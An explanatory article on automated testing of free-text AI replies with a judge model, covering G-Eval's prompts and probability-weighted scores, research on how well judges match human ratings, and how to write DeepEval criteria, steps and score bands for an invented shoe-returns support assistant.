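# Testing free-text AI output with a judge model: G-Eval, evaluation steps and pass thresholds

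## What a judge-model test is and when it is needed

A judge-model test is an automated software test in which one language model, the judge model, scores text written by another system, the system under test. Developers use it for applications that answer in free text, such as support assistants and summarisers, where many wordings can be correct. The judge model reads the output alongside a short written description of the quality being tested and returns a score. The test passes if the score reaches a threshold. The best-known metric for these tests is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed in *G-EVAL* for rating summaries and chatbot replies. Several testing tools now include a version of it.

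### The returns example

An invented shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. Its support assistant runs on a language model, and a customer asks it whether she can still return shoes she bought five weeks ago. Five weeks is 35 days, so the right answer is no. The assistant gets this right, and the shop's developers save its reply as the reference answer, meaning an answer they know to be acceptable and can compare later ones with:

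> We accept returns within 30 days of purchase, so after five weeks you can no longer return the shoes.

Asked again, the assistant produces a reply that is just as correct and shares hardly any words with the saved one. Call it the reworded answer:

> Sorry, those are past our 30-day limit, so we can't take them back.

On another run it produces the 60-day answer, which reads perfectly well and is wrong:

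> We accept returns within 60 days of purchase, so after five weeks you can still return the shoes.

A useful test passes the reworded answer and fails the 60-day answer. Failing an acceptable output, such as the reworded answer, is a false fail and wastes some of a developer's time. Passing an unacceptable output, such as the 60-day answer, is a false pass and can lead a customer to post shoes to a shop that won't take them.

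### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The token probability is the probability the model gives to one particular next piece of text. The usual conversion is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

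where z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy support agent with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
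| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. At temperature 1.0, the toy agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the rest. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one different word near the start can change everything after it.

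Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't fix this, even though it makes the software take the most probable token every time and so should, in theory, make the output repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking one model for 1,000 replies to the same prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and more splits followed.

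The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The shop's assistant might therefore word a reply differently at noon and at 3 a.m., even if the shop has changed nothing. Rounding probably still matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Qi and Liu, 2026) examined token probabilities and found significant variation except where a probability was close to 0 or 1.

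Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies after rewriting the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate trial, a batch of 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A shop that rents its model over the internet can't make that change, and it may not be able to set the temperature either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

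Hydari and Iqbal also list causes of variation unrelated to the model's arithmetic, such as retrieved documents, live databases and changes of model version. If the shop's assistant searches the website before it replies, and one day the search returns an old policy page, the model is working from different text and no sampling setting can correct for that. This could easily produce the 60-day answer.

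### What string, overlap and embedding comparison do

A traditional software test compares the output with a fixed string. If that string is the reference answer, the reworded answer fails, and so would thousands of other correct replies. The 60-day answer also fails, but only because the test rejects everything except the reference answer. Such tests commonly ignore capitals and stray spaces, but that makes no difference here.

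Word-overlap metrics are more forgiving. ROUGE, in its simplest form, is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the output. BLEU works from the other side: it takes the output's single words and its runs of two, three and four words, checks what share of each occurs in the reference answer, combines the shares, and deducts something if the output is shorter than the reference. The scores below are illustrative and come from applying those rules to the invented replies, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

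| | Reference answer | Reworded answer | 60-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no |
| Exact match | pass | fail | fail |
| ROUGE (single words) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Both metrics score the wrong answer far above the right one. The reworded answer shares three words with the reference answer ("30", "so" and "we") but no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. The 60-day answer differs from the reference in only two places, but they contain the main point of the reply. Any threshold low enough to pass the reworded answer also passes the 60-day answer.

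Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The sample code in Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* asks a bot the same question about a returns policy in several phrasings, one full of typos, and averages the similarity of the replies. This is a reasonable measure of consistency, which is what Anthropic offers it for, but a bot that gave every customer the 60-day answer would score almost perfectly.

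An embedding model that compares answers with the reference answer should at least score the reworded answer higher than BLEU does. The 60-day answer is a concern because an embedding model would probably place it close to the reference answer, with which it shares its topic, its structure and 16 of its 18 words. Models differ on this, and a team that wants to rely on embeddings can test them in a few minutes on pairs like these.

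Three invented sentences can't show how well these metrics do in general. Researchers usually check that with rank correlation, which measures how closely a metric's ordering of outputs matches people's. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The two common versions are Kendall's and Spearman's. Kendall's is the number of pairs of outputs that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's converts the scores to ranks and uses the squared difference between each output's two ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is that difference and n is the number of outputs. If people rank four replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric swaps the last two, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Spearman's is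 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Liu and colleagues compared several metrics with human ratings of news summaries. Averaged over four qualities, the Spearman correlation was 0.192 for ROUGE on single words, 0.225 for BERTScore, a metric built on embeddings, and 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge model. Their results on factual consistency are closer to the shop's problem. For summaries that stay near the wording of the article, the correlation was 0.505 for BERTScore and 0.324 for a version of ROUGE. For summaries that rephrase more freely, those two metrics had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.008 and −0.011), while G-Eval reached 0.537. ROUGE still counts words, but judge models have improved a great deal since these 2023 results.

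A correlation of 0.5 is far from agreement, though, and even a perfect correlation would not show whether scores are consistently too high or too low. A metric that scores every output 0.3 too high still ranks them correctly, but more wrong answers pass the threshold. For a pass-or-fail test, the numbers of false passes and false fails matter more than correlation.

### The parts of a judge-model test

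The table sets out the returns test as a judge-model test, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | What it is | In the returns test |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | One input, the output produced for it and, where available, a reference answer or source text | The question about the shoes, the reworded answer, the reference answer |
| Criterion | A short statement of the quality to judge | "The output agrees with the reference answer on the time limit and on whether the customer can return the shoes." |
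| Judge model | The language model that applies the criterion | A model the developers choose |
| Score | The number that comes out of the judging | 0.9 |
| Pass threshold | The lowest score at which the test passes | 0.5 |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | Pass |

With the 60-day answer in the test case, the developers would hope for a score of about 0.1 and a fail. The result depends on the judge model and on how well they wrote the criterion. The judge is also a language model, so its score can change between runs for the reasons given above.

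*Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to the Python testing library DeepEval, describes the same plan. The developer fills in a test case with the input, the actual output and the expected output, then writes the criterion as an ordinary sentence. The library returns a score between 0 and 1 with a written reason, and the test passes if the score is at or above the threshold. The default threshold is 0.5 for every metric, from factual correctness to toxicity, so it can't reflect what this shop will tolerate.

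A judge model can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, which suits a team choosing between two versions of its prompt. A release test needs a separate score for each output, because the better of two replies may still not be good enough to send. Given the 60-day answer and another that promises 90 days, the judge model may well choose the 60-day answer, which is still wrong.

A test case may include a reference answer. Without one in the returns example, the judge model receives only a question about shoes and a clear, polite reply with a plausible time limit. It can't detect that the limit is wrong because it doesn't have the shop's policy. The developers could instead supply the policy page as source text, which would also let the judge model check the limit and would spare them writing an answer for every question. Scoring without a reference answer works for qualities visible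 in the reply itself, such as tone or whether it addresses the question. It is also often the only option for live conversations, where nobody has written the right answer in advance.

### When ordinary code is the better test

A judge model costs money on every call and can be wrong, so it makes sense to use it only for questions that code can't answer. In *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, Anthropic ranks grading by code first for speed and reliability, and advises testing a judge model's reliability before using it at scale. Code can check whether an output is valid JSON, search it for a forbidden phrase, or check the application's log to see whether the assistant called the refund function and for what amount. If the answer is just a number, the prompt can ask for the number alone, and code can check it by exact match. An Anthropic tutorial does this with a question about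 how many legs something has.

Even on the returns example, code would do fairly well. A search for "30" passes the reference answer and the reworded answer and fails the 60-day answer, so it sorts all three correctly, which BLEU did not. It also gives the same result every time. But it would pass "Our limit is 30 days, so five weeks is no problem", which is wrong, and fail "Sorry, you're a few days past our return window", which is correct but contains no number. The search is a good test if the shop wants every reply to state the limit. A judge model is needed to check whether the reply draws the right conclusion from it.

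Many tests need both code checks and a judge model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches one for a support agent handling a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the ticket's status is now "resolved". A judge model assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The same article describes a travel agent that tells the customer at the end of a conversation that the flight is booked. A judge model that reads only the conversation can't verify the booking, so the test should query the reservations database.

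## How G-Eval turns a criterion into a score

For G-Eval, the developer writes only a short introduction to the task and a criterion. The judge model uses these to write its own evaluation steps, then fills in a form with a score. Liu and colleagues designed the method to score qualities such as coherence, and in their version the judge model receives a news article and a summary of it, with no reference answer. The same method can be used for the returns test with small changes.

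### Building the prompt

The prompt opens with the task introduction. For summaries, this tells the judge model that it will receive one summary of a news article and should rate it on one metric. The criterion and its scale come next. For example, coherence is rated from 1 to 5, and a coherent summary is well organised, with each sentence building on the last.

To get the evaluation steps, the developer adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model produced three steps: read the article and identify its main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought". The name is a little confusing, because chain of thought usually means a model's written reasoning about a particular case, while these steps are general instructions used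 for every summary.

The software then combines the introduction, criterion and steps with the article and the summary in one prompt. The prompt ends with a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", which contains the word "Coherence" and a blank. The judge model should write a digit next.

An illustrative prompt for the returns test might read:

> You will see a customer's question, a reference answer and a reply from a shop's support assistant. Rate the reply on one metric.
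>
> Evaluation criterion: Agreement (1–5). The reply agrees with the reference answer on the time limit and on whether the customer can return the shoes.
>
> Evaluation steps:
> 1. Find the time limit and the conclusion in the reference answer.
> 2. Look for both in the reply and compare them.
> 3. Assign a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means full agreement.
>
> [Question, reference answer and reply]
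>
> Evaluation form (scores only). Agreement:

In the 2023 G-Eval method, the evaluation steps are part of a single prompt, and the judge model gives one score for the whole output. The method is commonly misdescribed as having the judge model answer yes, no or unsure to each step, after which software adds up the answers. The paper does include one yes/no prompt, for a benchmark on factual errors, but that prompt contains a single question about the whole summary.

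Other methods do score item by item. *AutoChecklist* (2026) describes a software library in which the judge model checks an output against a list. One of the paper's experiments converts the share of items passed into a 1–5 score by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1, so an output that passes three out of four items gets a 4. A checklist also shows the developer which item failed, whereas a G-Eval score of 2 on the returns prompt could come from the wrong time limit, the wrong conclusion or both.

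### From digit to weighted score

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using the digit that the judge model writes as the score. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale, so the scores hardly vary and can't correlate well with other ratings. Models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces ties. If 16 summaries of one article share five possible scores, some have to tie, however much they differ.

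Their solution uses the probability of every possible score. If the scores on the form are s₁ to sₙ and the judge model gives score sᵢ the probability p(sᵢ), then

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

GPT-4 did not report token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled scores per summary.

The table applies the formula to three replies from the shop's assistant. The probabilities are illustrative.

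| Reply | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest digit | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reworded answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 5 | 4.60 |
| "Sorry, you're a few days past our return window" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.16 |
| The 60-day answer | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.40 |

For the reworded answer, the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.12 + 1.00 + 3.45 = 4.60. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts this to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 60-day answer scores 0.10. The first two replies would tie at 5 if each were scored by its most likely digit. The weighted score separates them, which seems right because the second reply never states the time limit.

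An average can also hide the judge model's uncertainty. If the model put half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the score would be 3.00, the same as if it put all its probability on 3. In the returns test, an even split would mean that the model gave equal odds to the reply being right or wrong, and a developer would want to know that.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities of the scores add up to 1. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may not, because the model can give some probability to tokens that aren't scores. If a tenth of the probability went to such tokens, the reworded answer's 4.60 would drop to 4.14. Dividing the result by the total probability of the five digits fixes this.

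### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with human ratings on three benchmarks. One of them, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. People rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlations measure how closely a metric's ordering of the 16 summaries of an article matches the human ordering, averaged over all the articles.

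The strongest earlier metric was UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate text by answering questions about it. Its average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.474, compared with 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4. Most of G-Eval's lead came from relevance (0.547 against 0.426), and the two were almost equal on coherence (0.582 against 0.575). G-Eval with GPT-3.5 averaged 0.401, so the method beat UniEval only with the better judge model.

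Topical-Chat contains 360 replies to 60 conversations, with human ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of a supplied fact. Two-thirds of the replies came from a language model. G-Eval's Spearman correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval. The two methods were much closer on Pearson's correlation (0.575 for G-Eval using GPT-4 and 0.552 for UniEval), which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

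The earlier figures on factual consistency come from QAGS, the third benchmark. Across the two sets of summaries in QAGS, G-Eval averaged 0.611 with GPT-4 and 0.461 with GPT-3.5, while UniEval averaged 0.575.

A correlation of around 0.5 leaves a lot of doubt about any single output. G-Eval's average Kendall correlation on SummEval was 0.418. If there were no ties, that would mean the judge and the human raters put 71% of pairs of summaries in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

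With a correlation of 0.5, the best straight-line prediction of where people would rank a summary, based on where the judge ranks it, has a typical error only 13% smaller than always guessing the middle (√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87). Much of the error cancels out over hundreds of outputs, so the same judge may be quite good at showing which of two systems writes better summaries. A release test that passes or fails each reply separately doesn't get that benefit.

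These numbers don't transfer directly to the shop. Human raters disagree, so even an ideal judge would score below 1 on SummEval. The returns test is also probably easier than grading coherence, because the 60-day answer clearly contradicts the reference answer.

### What the steps and the weighting add

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on SummEval with parts of the method removed. The barest prompt asked only for a score from 1 to 5 on each quality, with no detailed introduction, criterion or steps. The table gives each version's Spearman correlations, with the plain average across the four qualities in the last column.

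| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Without weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

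The published averages for GPT-4 don't match those calculated from the columns next to them, although UniEval's does. It isn't clear which numbers are wrong. By either set of averages, the generated steps and the weighting each add only 0.01 to 0.02. The bare request does surprisingly well, beating UniEval's 0.474 by its published average and falling just short by the recalculated one.

Weighting helped the weaker judge model more. GPT-3.5's average was 0.346 without it and 0.401 with it.

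Kendall's correlation moved the other way, rising from 0.418 to 0.446 when the researchers removed the weighting. They attributed this to ties. For example, suppose people rank four replies A, B, C, D from worst to best, and the judge model's whole-number scores are 2, 4, 4 and 5. Five pairs are in the right order, none is in the wrong order, and B and C tie. Statistics software usually computes a version called tau-b, which allows for ties by dividing by √((N − t₁)(N − t₂)) instead of by the number of pairs N, where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. Here that gives 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

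Weighted scores would break the tie. The correlation rises to 1 if they put B and C in the right order, and drops to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, if they put them in the wrong order. The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, so the weighting has to break about three in four ties correctly to keep the correlation where it was. A judge that gives tied scores on close calls can therefore get a higher correlation than one that separates them.

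Liu and colleagues treat Spearman's correlation as the fairer measure, though ties affect it too. In the same example it is 0.95 with the tie, and 1 or 0.80 without it, depending on how the tie is broken. It still rose by 0.012 with weighting, which is some evidence that the extra detail in the scores is real.

### Chiang and Lee's re-test

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, noticed how small the gain from the generated steps was and asked whether it would hold up with another judge model. They used ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) on SummEval and Topical-Chat, and averaged 20 sampled scores for each output. One pair of prompts differed only in whether it included the generated steps. Then they left the steps out and varied the way the prompt asked for the score. Their Pearson correlations for SummEval were:

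| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

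The steps improved results on coherence, consistency and relevance but worsened them on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. Kendall's correlation for fluency, however, was slightly higher with the steps. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to three qualities and lowered the correlation for the fourth, use of the supplied fact, from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, since the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

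Asking for an explanation had a larger effect. On SummEval, both prompts that asked for one beat the G-Eval prompt on every quality, and on Topical-Chat they did at least about as well. For use of the supplied fact, the correlation rose from 0.311 to 0.725 when ChatGPT analysed the reply before scoring it. The prompts that asked for an explanation were also less sensitive to temperature. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the G-Eval prompt's correlation on coherence from 0.450 to 0.356, while the score-then-explanation prompt's correlation fell only from 0.557 to 0.548.

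It is unclear why asking for an explanation improves the scores. They improved even when the model wrote the score first, before there was any explanation to draw on. They also improved on most qualities with the free-answer prompt, although ChatGPT mostly replied to it with just a number. Chiang and Lee suggest, but didn't test, that an instruction to explain pushes the model towards scores that are easier to justify. They recommend always asking for an explanation and treating the generated steps as optional.

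Chiang and Lee also had doubts about the original experiment. The fluency prompt that Liu and colleagues released uses a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters used a scale of 1 to 5 and a rather different criterion. The released fluency results came from a prompt without generated steps, unlike those for the other three qualities, even though Liu and colleagues wrote that fluency gained the most from the steps. Chiang and Lee couldn't reproduce the published correlations even from the released code and GPT-4 responses, and they noted that the Topical-Chat table's caption and column headings list different statistics.

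Their re-test covers only one judge model and two benchmarks, and they had to write the Topical-Chat prompts themselves because the originals weren't public. Still, it makes the 2023 case for generated steps look weak.

### What later judge models show

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test the parts of G-Eval separately, and the weighting has held up best. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four judge models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with people's. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without giving an explanation, switching from the most likely digit to the weighted average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. Both responses had the same most likely digit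 in 17% of those cases, and the weighted average picked the right one in 72% of these ties.

*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge model's separate scores for two responses conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's conflict rate was 27.95% for plain scores and 23.18% for G-Eval's weighted scores. Some of that drop occurs because weighted scores tie less often, and a tie counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

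The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's 2025 experiments, reasoning before the score gave worse results in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the weighted average. After writing its reasoning, the model put nearly all the probability on one score, so the weighted average stayed close to that score. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chiang and Lee, who sampled 20 answers per output, each with its own explanation, and averaged the scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one explanation per judgement.

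Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged five sampled scores from GPT-4o and found that asking for explanations helped more when the prompt lacked a reference answer and a description of each score. Without either, the correlation with human ratings was 0.487 with explanations and 0.422 without. With both, it was 0.666 with explanations and 0.664 without. The shop's prompt has a reference answer and a specific criterion, so asking for reasons may improve its scores little, though a developer looking into a failed test may still want the reasons.

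Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, gave the G-Eval prompts to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and found no general advantage on SummEval. DeepSeek-R1's average Kendall correlation was 0.351, compared with 0.399 for DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without the extra reasoning. On consistency, R1 did much better than V3 (0.565 against 0.331), which may matter more than the average to a team that cares about facts.

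*AllSummedUp* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025) re-ran G-Eval on SummEval with two openly available models and found almost no correlation with human ratings on fluency. With Gemma 3 27B, the Spearman correlation was −0.01 on fluency and between 0.52 and 0.62 on the other three qualities. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it was −0.07 on fluency and between 0.38 and 0.48 on the others. Herserant and Guigue generally reused published code, so they may have inherited the faulty fluency prompt.

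In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote a new prompt in G-Eval's format and got an even worse result. They measured agreement with expert ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on three qualities, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency, possibly because the prompt asked for text free of formatting problems and every SummEval summary is in lower case. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the judge models' internal activity, and these scored 0.56 or higher on fluency. A judge model's internal activity can apparently contain information about a quality even when its score for that quality is misleading, perhaps because the criterion asks for something else.

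Few of these studies compare the complete method with a simpler prompt. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) compares G-Eval with direct scoring by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 on software tasks. All three followed human ratings fairly closely on code translated between programming languages, but poorly on summaries of code, where correlations barely reached 0.3. The task affected agreement with human ratings far more than the choice between G-Eval and a plain prompt did.

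More recent work compares plain prompts with detailed prompts other than G-Eval's. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on long documents. A detailed scoring guide raised the model's average Spearman correlation from 0.520 to 0.565 with reasoning switched off, and from 0.365 to 0.451 with it on. However, with reasoning off, the guide lowered the correlation on one of the four measures from 0.339 to 0.238. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists brought some judge models, such as Gemma 2 27B, closer to human ratings but made little difference to others.

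In the study closest to the returns test, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged whether the answers in 600 question-and-answer pairs were correct. The design of the prompt rarely changed the judges' overall accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. If the shop's judge model behaved the same way, adding evaluation steps might leave the total number of errors about the same but replace some false passes with false fails. The shop might well prefer that, since a false pass is the worse mistake.

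## Writing the criterion, the evaluation steps and the score bands

To build the returns test, a developer has to tell the judge model what to check, which texts to read and what each score means. DeepEval's version of the metric, a Python class called GEval, has a setting for each of these. The introductory example in Ip (2026), *deepeval 4.3.5*, is close to the returns test. A customer asks what happens if some shoes don't fit, the reference answer offers a 30-day full refund, and the assistant offers the same refund in slightly different words. The one-sentence criterion is whether the output is correct based on the reference answer.

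That's enough when the two replies agree on everything. It doesn't specify how the judge model should score a reply that leaves out the time limit, or one that adds an offer of store credit.

### The settings in GEval

DeepEval calls the reference answer the "expected output" and the reply under test the "actual output". The main settings are:

| Setting | What the developer supplies | In the returns test |
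|---|---|---|
| `criteria` | The quality to judge, in a sentence or two | Agreement with the reference answer |
| `evaluation_steps` | Instructions for the judge model to follow | The five steps given below |
| `evaluation_params` | The test-case fields the judge model sees | Question, actual output, expected output |
| `rubric` | Score bands, each describing a range of scores from 0 to 10 | The four bands given below |
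| `threshold` | The pass threshold, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The layout isn't peculiar to DeepEval. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* also separates criteria, evaluation steps and a rating rubric.

Score bands can't overlap, though a band can cover a single score. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also wants the bands to cover the whole range. The judge model picks a whole number, which Confident AI considers more reliable than a decimal, and the software divides it by 10.

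The sample bands in DeepEval's G-Eval documentation are 0–2 for "Factually incorrect", 3–6 for "Mostly correct", 7–9 for correct answers that lack minor details, and 10 for complete correctness. With the default threshold of 0.5, a "mostly correct" answer fails if the judge model gives it a 4 and passes if it gives it a 5, but the band's description doesn't distinguish between the two scores. It's better to end a band just below the threshold.

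If the developer leaves out `evaluation_params`, the list of fields to judge, GEval judges the whole trace, which is the record of every model call, search and tool call behind the reply. This is useful for checking whether the assistant looked up the right policy page, but it is a different test from judging selected fields.

### Why the steps should be fixed

If the developer supplies only a criterion, GEval has the judge model write new evaluation steps from it on every run. One run might produce "Check that the output covers every detail in the expected output" and the next "Check that the output reaches the same conclusion". The reworded answer could lose points under the first but not the second, even though neither the assistant nor the criterion has changed.

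The 2023 method used one set of steps for every summary and kept the criterion in the scoring prompt. DeepEval's version uses the criterion only to generate the steps, according to Confident AI. If the criterion mentions the time limit but the generated steps omit it, the judge model may never be told to check it.

DeepEval recommends starting with a short criterion, reading the steps the model generates from it, and then putting them in `evaluation_steps` so they stay the same between runs. Keeping the steps constant makes sense for any release test and has little downside, since the evidence that model-written steps improve scores is weak.

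DeepEval's documentation also tells developers to pass either a criterion or steps, not both, but its first example passes both, as does the sample code in Datadog's *DeepEval Evaluations*. If GEval accepts the combination, the criterion probably has no effect, because supplying steps skips the stage that uses it. A developer could then waste time rewording a criterion that never reaches the judge model. To check the installed version, the developer can pass an irrelevant criterion, such as whether the reply is in French, together with the returns steps. GEval's verbose mode prints the steps it uses, and the score should show whether the criterion matters.

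### From "Is the answer correct?" to explicit steps

Suppose the shop's first criterion is "Is the answer correct?" Without a reference answer or the policy, the judge model will probably pass the 60-day answer. Adding the reference answer mostly solves that problem, but "correct" is still vague. In an article on common uses of G-Eval, DeepEval gives this question as an example of a criterion that can produce inconsistent scores. It advises developers to specify which facts are critical, how much an omission matters and which variations are acceptable.

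DeepEval's sample steps for correctness make those choices by telling the judge model to look for contradictions with the expected output, penalise omitted detail heavily, and accept vague language and differences of opinion. For the shop, the instructions on omitted detail and vague language should be reversed. The reworded answer doesn't mention the purchase date or the five weeks, so it could lose points for omissions that no customer would care about. The vague answer "It may be a little late to return those" leaves the customer unsure whether to post the shoes.

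The shop's developers need their own rules:

| Problem | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "You can still return the shoes." | Fail |
| Omission | "Sorry, you're a few days past our return window." | Pass with a lower score if only the time limit is missing |
| Extra claim | "Those are past our 30-day limit, but we can offer store credit." | Fail unless the reference answer or policy supports it |
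| Vague wording | "It may be a little late to return those." | Fail, because the customer still doesn't know |

Another shop could reasonably decide differently. If the law or company policy requires every reply to state the time limit, a reply that leaves it out should fail. The judge model can't work out which kind of shop it is judging for.

The decisions turn into these evaluation steps:

1. In the expected output, find the time limit and whether the customer can return the item.
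2. Find what the actual output tells the customer about returning the item. If it only says that a return may or may not be possible, treat the conclusion as missing.
3. Compare the two conclusions by meaning. Ignore differences in wording, tone and length.
4. If the actual output gives a time limit, compare it with the one in the expected output. Note if it gives none.
5. List any other offer or promise in the actual output, and check whether the expected output supports it.

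The score bands then say what the findings are worth:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The conclusion or the stated time limit contradicts the expected output. |
| 3–4 | There is no contradiction, but the conclusion is missing or there is an unsupported promise. |
| 5–8 | The conclusion is right and there is no unsupported promise, but the time limit is missing. |
| 9–10 | The conclusion and time limit are right, and there is no unsupported promise. |

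The steps contain no scores because Confident AI recommends defining scores in the bands and reports worse results when developers mix score definitions with the steps. DeepEval's sample instruction to "heavily penalize" omissions doesn't quite follow that advice.

The next table gives the likely verdicts on the three answers from the running example. They are illustrative expectations, not measurements.

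| Version | Reference answer | Reworded answer | 60-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the answer correct?", without a reference answer | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| The same criterion, with the reference answer | Pass | Probably pass | Probably fail |
| DeepEval's sample steps | Pass | Uncertain | Fail |
| The shop's steps and bands | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A weighted average can land in a band to which the judge model gave no probability. If the judge gives scores of 10 and 2 equal probability, the average is 6, which is in the band for a correct reply with no time limit.

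Developers can test new evaluation steps before anyone has labelled outputs. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use two suitable measures in *AutoMetrics*. They make a worse version and an equal-quality version of each existing output, then score all three. Sensitivity is the share of worsened outputs that score below their originals. Stability is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores of the originals and their equal-quality versions.

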